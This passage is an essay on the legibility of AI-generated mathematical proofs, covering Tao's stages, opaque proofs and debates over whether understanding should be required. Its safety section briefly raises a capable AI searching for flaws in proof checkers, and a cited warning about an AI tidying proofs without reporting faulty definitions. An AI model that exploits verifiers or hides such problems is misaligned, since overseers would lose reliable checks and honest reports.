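Even a specialist may be unable to understand a proof by reading the paper directly. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine spent two hours on a paper by Claude about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, then gave up because it was too complicated and "not human". This was probably the paper on the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic paid two of its own mathematicians to study and validate that proof and write a concise, informal note on it for experts.

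### Tao's five stages

The explanations by Radziwiłł and others are only one step towards making a result part of mathematics. Tao (2026) describes five steps in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, and arrives at them by asking what would go wrong if mathematicians aimed only at the earlier ones.

If the aim is to *generate* as many proofs as possible, many will be wrong, so people must also *verify* them. People may still not understand a verified proof, so someone has to *explain* it. The explanation is of little use unless other mathematicians *digest* the result and start using it in their own work. Finally, the field has to *absorb* the result into its textbooks and standard theory, with what Tao calls the right proof instead of the first one. He thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable. It also produces the theories that AI systems learn from.

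In the past, a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually made some progress on all five stages, because finding the proof required understanding it. Tao expects AI to speed up the first two stages far more than the others, creating a backlog of unexplained proofs at the third stage and explained ones at the fourth. He calls this "proof indigestion".

Tao expects AI systems to get better at exposition too. At present they often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new idea, but training may correct this. He also warns that a proof can be written too smoothly. When people write up their own work, the hard parts tend to show. The author apologises for a lemma, changes notation, or has obviously rewritten a paragraph several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. As a student he found Jean Bourgain's papers very frustrating,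 but he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

A polished proof of AlphaProof's second Olympiad problem might introduce the key idea, the number *ab* + 1, in the same tone as the routine steps. A student could follow every sentence without realising which step they would never have thought of.

If Tao is right, training a model on readers' immediate judgements of clarity is risky, because readers may well prefer the smoother text. A better test would measure what they can do after reading it.

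### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used a test of that kind in chess to find out whether people could learn something from AlphaZero that human players didn't already know.

Researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had found one continuation much better than another, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. Many such patterns are useless to a person, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They showed examples of each pattern to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and kept the pattern only if that version then played better in new positions of the same kind. They also kept only patterns that AlphaZero's own games captured better than games between people did.

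Four leading grandmasters then took part in three sessions. In the first, they solved puzzles built around the concepts, without feedback. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for puzzles of the same kind. In the third, they solved new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each solved only about a dozen puzzles per session, and the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice alone.

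The grandmasters learned from examples, since nobody could define the concepts for them in words. A player who finds AlphaZero's move in a new position has learned something usable, but may still be unable to say why the move is good. Mathematicians would also want the explanation. Still, the study's design could be adapted to proofs, for example by testing whether people who have studied a machine-made lemma can use its method on a problem they haven't seen. Success would be stronger evidence of understanding than a quick judgement about whether a solution is correct.

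### The 200-terabyte proof

These methods depend on there being an explanation to find, but some theorems may have none much shorter than the list of cases that proves them. The Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem is the best-known candidate.

A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can all be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that they can't. They showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

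The number 7,825 belongs to the triples (625, 7,800, 7,825) and (5,180, 5,865, 7,825). If the first two numbers of one triple are red and the first two of the other are blue, colouring 7,825 either red or blue makes one of the triples a single colour. The theorem implies that every valid colouring of the numbers below 7,825 produces a conflict like this, in these triples or in others that contain 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825, a figure with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them one by one.

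A related puzzle shows how a program avoids that. The task is to colour each number from 1 to 5 red or blue so that *a* + *b* = *c* never holds with all three the same colour (*a* and *b* may be equal). By symmetry, we can assume 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. This makes 3 blue, because 1 + 3 = 4, and 5 blue, because 1 + 4 = 5. But then 2 + 3 = 5 is all blue, so no colouring works. The first choice forced all the others, so there was no need to check all 32 colourings.

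For Pythagorean triples, the forced moves run out, and the program has to pick another number and try both colours. Heule and colleagues used one kind of program to pick numbers whose colours would force many others. They split the problem into about a million parts this way, then split those further. Another kind of program solved the pieces. Whenever it reached a contradiction, it identified the choices that caused it and recorded a rule against combining them again. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores.

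The programs recorded every rule they deduced, and a separate, simpler program checked that each rule followed and that the parts covered every possibility. The full record is almost 200 terabytes, and reading it at 1,000 characters a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take well over a million years. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the record, and another group later used Coq to verify the result, including the translation of the problem into logic.

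The plan of this proof fits into a few paragraphs, so it isn't opaque in the way that AlphaProof's solution to the sixth problem is. But nobody can explain why the result is true. The reducibility cases in the four-colour theorem all use the same argument about crossing chains, whereas the rules recorded here concern particular combinations of numbers, and nobody has found a common pattern that would replace them.

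There might be a short proof that no colouring of all the whole numbers works, which is part of the theorem. It would only have to show that colourings fail by some limit, which could be far above 7,825. The puzzle about sums is encouraging because in 1917 Issai Schur gave a short proof that, for any number of colours, such colourings stop being possible at some point. Finding the exact point can be much harder. With two colours the last number that works is 4, and with five it is 160, which Heule established a century later with a proof ten times larger than the one for Pythagorean triples. So people may one day understand why the colouring must fail without understanding why it fails at 7,825.

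### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a result that explains why some proofs have to be long. Take a consistent formal system *S* that can handle arithmetic, and let *G* be the statement "no proof of this statement in *S* has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

Suppose *S* had a shorter proof of *G*. Then *G* would be false, and *S* could prove this by checking that proof. *S* would therefore prove both *G* and its opposite, which a consistent system can't do, so *G* is true. *G* is also provable in *S*, because a proof can check each of the finitely many texts with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirm that none is a proof of *G*. But since *G* is true, any proof of it in *S* must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

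The argument in the last paragraph was short because it assumed that *S* is consistent, which *S* can't prove. Adding that assumption as an axiom gives *G* a short formal proof. By Gödel's theorem, stronger systems can shorten some proofs in this way by as much as one likes.

It follows that Lean's logic, like any other fixed system of this kind, has theorems that are easy to state but whose proofs are all too long to write down. No shortening tool could help with those unless people accepted new axioms. The Pythagorean triples theorem isn't necessarily one of them. Gödel built *G* to have no short proof, but nobody chose the colouring problem for that reason, and a theorem with one very long proof may also have a short one.

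The 200 terabytes may also reflect the method of proof rather than the complexity of the result. Programs like Heule's work mostly by resolution, a simple rule that combines two "or" statements into a third. Counting shows that if *n* + 1 pigeons sit in *n* holes, some hole contains at least two of them. In 1985 Armin Haken, a son of Wolfgang Haken, proved that the number of steps needed to prove this by resolution grows exponentially with *n*. A person who saw only the resolution proof might conclude that the fact was hopelessly complicated, because the proof doesn't use the idea of counting.

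Perhaps a comparable idea would shorten the Pythagorean triples proof. Showing that no such idea exists would require ruling out every short proof, and there are far too many texts of even a thousand characters to check one by one.

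## Whether legibility should be required alongside correctness

If correctness were the only requirement, the theorem about Pythagorean triples would be accepted, along with the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. Also requiring that somebody can explain the theorem would exclude the one about Pythagorean triples. Mathematicians were discussing this choice before the Riemann proof appeared. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports on interviews, conducted over about a year and a half, about how mathematicians would react to a proof of the hypothesis that Lean accepted but nobody understood.

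### The case for accepting any correct proof

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said he would check the formal statement and then check the proof with several independent kernels. If they all accepted it, he would call the proof a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. He expects researchers could then work through it piece by piece.

A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would most immediately benefit theorems that assume it. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia puts the number of papers that do so in the hundreds or thousands. For example, a well-known test decides whether a number *n* is prime by running a simple check with each whole number up to 2(ln *n*)², which is at most about 106,000 checks if *n* has 100 digits. Mathematicians have proved that this test never fails, but only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A verified proof of the generalised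 hypothesis would remove that assumption, even if no one could understand the proof.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reply that nobody goes through the literature deleting "if" clauses, and that the interesting ideas in a conditional theorem are valid either way. That is true of the ideas, but someone who runs the primality test also wants to know that its answers are right. Daniel Litt has a better reply. He told the interviewer that a proof too complex to read would mainly increase people's confidence in something they already strongly believed. By the same reasoning, an unreadable proof is more valuable when it contradicts the experts, as OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would.

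Mathematicians already rely on some theorems that no one person can check. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, gives the classification of finite simple groups as an example and expects people to use opaque AI-generated results in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because specialists understood the separate parts of the classification, while Alpöge says he doesn't fully understand the central part of his own proof.

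De Moura's position also depends on understanding coming later, as it sometimes does. In early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős Problem 728, and Moradifam reports that a mathematician named Sothanaphan then turned it into a readable argument. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI systems to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". If these predictions are right, a rule that held back every opaque proof would delay useful results because of a temporary problem, although someone would still have to want the explanation once the answer was known.

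### Thurston's experience and Tao's penumbra

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston set aside the question of how mathematicians prove theorems and asked how they advance human understanding (Collas 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*).

Part of Thurston's evidence came from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He published the proofs in a conventional, forbidding style. Within a few years people were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he would soon solve its remaining problems. Thurston didn't think the subject was exhausted. He thought his papers were hard for newcomers to get into, and that his colleagues had wanted a way of thinking more than a list of answers. When he later studied three-dimensional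 spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, notes and background, and many people joined him.

This is one person's recollection of two fields, but Thurston understood his foliation proofs. If correct proofs by a human expert could drive people away from a subject, a large number of opaque ones might too. DeMillo and Lipton report that Tao also worries that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. Ono disagrees, and says a beautiful proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as worth looking for after an ugly one had been found.

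In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum, Tao wrote that a machine-generated proof can pass every test and still lack a "penumbra of additional insight and understanding". People who search for a proof gain this insight by trying different strategies, comparing them with earlier work and learning from their failures. Most of it stays with them, but some reaches readers through, for example, the order in which the proof introduces its ideas. Klowden and Tao include in the penumbra any reasoning that shows why an argument works, whether it would work elsewhere, and how someone might reconstruct it.

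Timothy Gowers gives an example from his childhood in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem, and he began by writing out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125
7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
6, 6

He found that the *n*th powers always lead to a row that repeats *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This didn't prove Fermat's last theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when he later studied them at school. If someone had given him a verified proof of the theorem on the first day, he would have missed this discovery.

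Eric Vergo, another participant in the forum thread, objected that AI systems leave a record of their search. Software can keep every failed attempt, error message and change of plan, which people forget or erase. Tao agreed that the records of AlphaEvolve's attempts had been valuable, and in some ways more interesting than its final results. Timothy Chow pointed out that recording every failed attempt can make an argument harder to follow. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents exchanged millions of messages, so a reader would need someone to find the useful ones first.

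### Is an unreadable proof still a proof?

Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a 20-billion-token Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read wouldn't be a proof *for him*. DeMillo and Lipton make the stronger claim that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read its proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. In their view, a machine-checked proof that nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified.

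That bit can still be worth having, as the primality test shows. Teller's reply to Tymoczko about the four-colour theorem also applies here: an argument doesn't stop being a proof because people can't follow it. This doesn't refute Ellenberg's claim, which is about what the proof would do for him.

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) ask what gives a proof its epistemic value, meaning its ability to do everything mathematicians need proofs to do. On the Standard View, an ordinary proof has this value because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that being formalisable is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have this value.

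On one view, correctness isn't sufficient for a proof to be valuable, because generating correct proofs contributes nothing to mathematics by itself. It isn't necessary either, because some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. For example, Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but every correct proof since has used the chains he introduced.

Some critics think the Standard View gets the order of explanation backwards. They argue that good proofs can usually be formalised because logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already found convincing. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who defends a version of the Standard View, thinks it is compatible with caring about understanding. For him, judging that a proof is correct means judging that a formal version exists, but mathematicians can want more from a proof than correctness.

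The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Weatherall and Wolfson say they deliberately don't focus on justification, meaning whether someone has good grounds for believing a theorem. Their argument gives mathematicians a reason to value an opaque proof less, but no reason to doubt the theorem.

Weatherall and Wolfson recall a 1999 thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought it would doom mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a more cheerful thought experiment by Litt, a library in which superintelligent AI systems have already written every possible proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and start reading,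 because their job is to understand things.

Rav and Litt both care about understanding, but they reach opposite conclusions, partly because Rav's oracle only tells people whether a statement is true, whereas Litt's library has proofs that people can study. An unreadable Lean proof is closer to the oracle's answers.

Litt also distinguishes between a proof that someone has explained badly and one so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. He expects many mathematicians to work on the first kind, with help from AI. The Riemann hypothesis proof seems to be at least partly of the first kind. Sernau's team cut it to less than a hundredth of its length, and specialists recognise many of its ingredients.

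### Safety and the limits of human checking

An opaque program or plan can do much more harm than an opaque theorem can by itself. People who don't trust the AI system that wrote the program or plan may want to read it before using it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that requiring legibility would fail in the cases that matter most. He thinks no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI systems and simple enough for people to check before they use it. A plan that powerful would depend on facts about the world that the AI knows and people don't. On this view, a legibility rule gives false reassurance, because people could follow every step of a plan and still not foresee its consequences.

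Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people would think of the trick that replaces four multiplications with three, but anyone who knows algebra can confirm that it works. Yudkowsky argues that a plan's effects on the world can't be checked so easily. People can safely use narrower outputs, such as a verified encryption routine, though he would say these are too weak to solve the problem he has in mind.

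In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro also assume that people won't be able to follow a much more capable system, but they are hopeful because people could let the system write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, then rely on a simple checker. David Dalrymple and colleagues generalize this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a specification of acceptable outcomes, a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model.

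Suppose an opaque program controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. In the world model, the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute and no other water gets in. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Once a minute, the program decides whether to run the pump for the next minute. If a checker confirms that the program never decides to run the pump when the tank holds more than 95 litres, the tank can't overflow in this model, however strangely the program makes its decisions. But if the real tank is outdoors, rain could make it overflow. Someone can notice that rain is missing by reading the world model, without reading the program.

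These proposals allow the program and the proof to be opaque, but people must understand the specification and the world model. That is manageable for a tank, but Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that it isn't for the most serious dangers, because nobody can model them in enough detail to prove much about them. Park argues in *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) that after a disaster such as a bridge collapse, investigators need to ask what the model left out, which a valid certificate can't show. The study by Fonseca and colleagues supports both critics on a smaller scale, since all the bugs they found lay outside the verified protocols.

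DeMillo and Lipton also doubt the checker. They argue that users must trust the AI's reasoning, the Lean kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They point to the bugs found in the summer of 2026, when Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. They are wrong about the AI's reasoning, since the kernel checks a proof however the AI found it. But flaws in the kernel, compiler or operating system do matter, especially if a capable AI system is searching for them. Checking a proof with several independent kernels is a better defence against such flaws than reading millions of lines of proof.

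### What institutions ask for now

Emily Riehl has proposed one of the strictest rules for AI-generated mathematics. In effect, she would not count AI-generated text as a proof unless it came with both a formal verification and an explanation in ordinary language. Her slide on the rule started the forum thread in which Tao described the penumbra.

This is deliberately stricter than the standard for people. Riehl argues that a human proof has more evidence behind it than appears on the page, since the author can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even if the written proof contains a mistake. Chow worried that nobody could clearly separate the two kinds of proof. He once served on a committee that awarded a prize to a proof partly contained in a Mathematica notebook, and he had to email one of its authors to get a crucial component. He also feared that people would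 hide their use of AI if admitting it meant months of work in Lean. That was a strong objection in November 2025, but AI systems have since made formalisation much easier, and the explanation is now likely to take more effort.

Windows on Theory quotes a more radical proposal, by Weinreich, for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Mathematics departments would give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions. This preference depends on where a proof comes from, not on whether people can follow it. It would favour a human paper that nobody could read over ChatGPT's solution to Erdős Problem 1196, which experts could explain.

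Official bodies have mostly given advice. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2 June 2026) urged mathematical organisations to set standards for results obtained by automated methods. It suggests these might include "human descriptions of central arguments", formal verification when appropriate, and outside review before submission. It also calls for results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed publications. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze praised it in a comment published by the University of Edinburgh and said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

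Twenty-five Fields medallists issued a statement on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) quotes their view that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned", because solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos* adds that the medallists criticised companies for announcing solutions before there was time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

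Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but didn't sign. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others have the opposite priority, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. If he is right, the case for a legibility rule can't assume that all mathematicians have the same goal, but it can still rest on what a community loses if it stops producing explanations. That loss hurts even people who mainly want to solve the next problem.

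On 21 September OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians, including Martin Hairer, who had signed the statement. According to NPR, the group will help review and communicate new results but won't advise on how fast OpenAI should pursue them. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts 15 days later.

Prizes and journals rely on the judgement of mathematicians. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 rules, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or another outlet the institute accepts. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. The rules don't specify whether mathematicians must understand a proof to accept it. After Hales's proof, the *Annals* adopted a policy conceding that referees might not check a computer calculation line by line.

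Safety standards for software are more explicit. ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in road vehicles, includes readability and comprehensibility among its aims for source code. DO-178C, for aircraft software, requires developers to trace their code back to requirements and to remove dead code. Tracing helps people find code that the specification allows but nobody asked for. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets formal proof replace some reviews and tests, so people don't have to do all the checking by reading.

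### Four possible rules

| What people must be able to follow | What the rule would help to catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement or specification | A theorem or requirement that isn't the intended one | Expert review of the definitions |
| Also the interfaces between parts | Parts that don't fit together, and false assumptions about the surroundings | Dividing the result into meaningful parts |
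| The whole proof or program | Behaviour that nobody thought to specify | Losing results that have no readable version |
| The statement at first, and an explanation by a deadline | The same as a legible statement at first, and missing ideas later | Experts' time, while people already use an opaque result |

A legible statement is the minimum reasonable requirement. In the forum thread, Kim Morrison suggested that an AI-generated project shouldn't count unless it states its main theorem in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. A reviewer could then ignore everything else. The reviewer also needs some expertise, as Vergo's experience shows. He spent about 100 hours having Claude Code write more than 3,000 lines of Lean on a topic he barely knew. Lean accepted the code, but he couldn't tell whether the theorem was the one he wanted.

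Even an expert may not see what is wrong with a statement until someone has studied the proof. DeMillo and Lipton cite Euler's 1750 formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took about another century of argument and counterexamples to work out which solids the theorem should cover. A proof checker would have rejected the false general statement, but it wouldn't have shown Euler which solids to exclude.

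The interfaces of a proof are the definitions and main lemmas that connect its parts. Klowden and Tao note that mathematicians became more comfortable with large computer proofs partly because they confined the computations to separate, clearly stated lemmas. For the Riemann hypothesis, someone could require a readable formal statement of each of Rubinstein's 15 steps, even if the proofs between them stayed opaque. Specialists could then see what each step achieves and reuse it. For software, reading the interfaces could have revealed that CertiGC's two specifications contradicted each other, or that Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network.

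Legible interfaces would also help shared libraries. Joseph Myers warned that an AI system might write a thousand proofs on top of awkward definitions and tidy up each one without reporting that the definitions were causing the trouble. People who read the definitions and lemmas together could notice the problem.

Requiring the whole proof or program to be legible has much greater drawbacks. It would exclude the proofs of the Pythagorean triples theorem and perhaps the four-colour theorem, and Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. Reading the rest of a verified proof also adds little evidence that the theorem is true. The requirement makes more sense for programs, because reading them can reveal behaviour the specification doesn't cover and helps maintainers change the code later. But the version that runs needn't be legible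 if a proof links it to a readable one, as in Fiat Cryptography.

Setting a deadline for explaining a verified proof would let people use the theorem in the meantime. Park suggests funding this work through "comprehension residencies", in which mathematicians would reconstruct and simplify important machine-made proofs. He also wants independent public offices to examine machine reasoning in fields such as medicine and infrastructure. Neither proposal includes a deadline, but a deadline would probably achieve little without paid experts.

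It is hard to know what to do when the deadline passes, since the theorem doesn't become false and people who have built on it won't stop using it. A journal or prize committee could withhold credit, though, so it seems sensible to require a legible statement before accepting that a theorem is true, and an explanation before giving its producers full recognition. Litt's second kind of proof would need an exception. It may be impossible to show that no short explanation exists, so the committee would have to judge whether the producers had seriously tried to find one.

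Such a rule would also make authors responsible for making their proofs understandable, as Riehl, DeMillo and Lipton think they should be. As mathematical writing becomes easier to produce, Riehl wants authors to take back some of the work they now leave to readers. For the Riemann hypothesis proof, other people had to write the guides.
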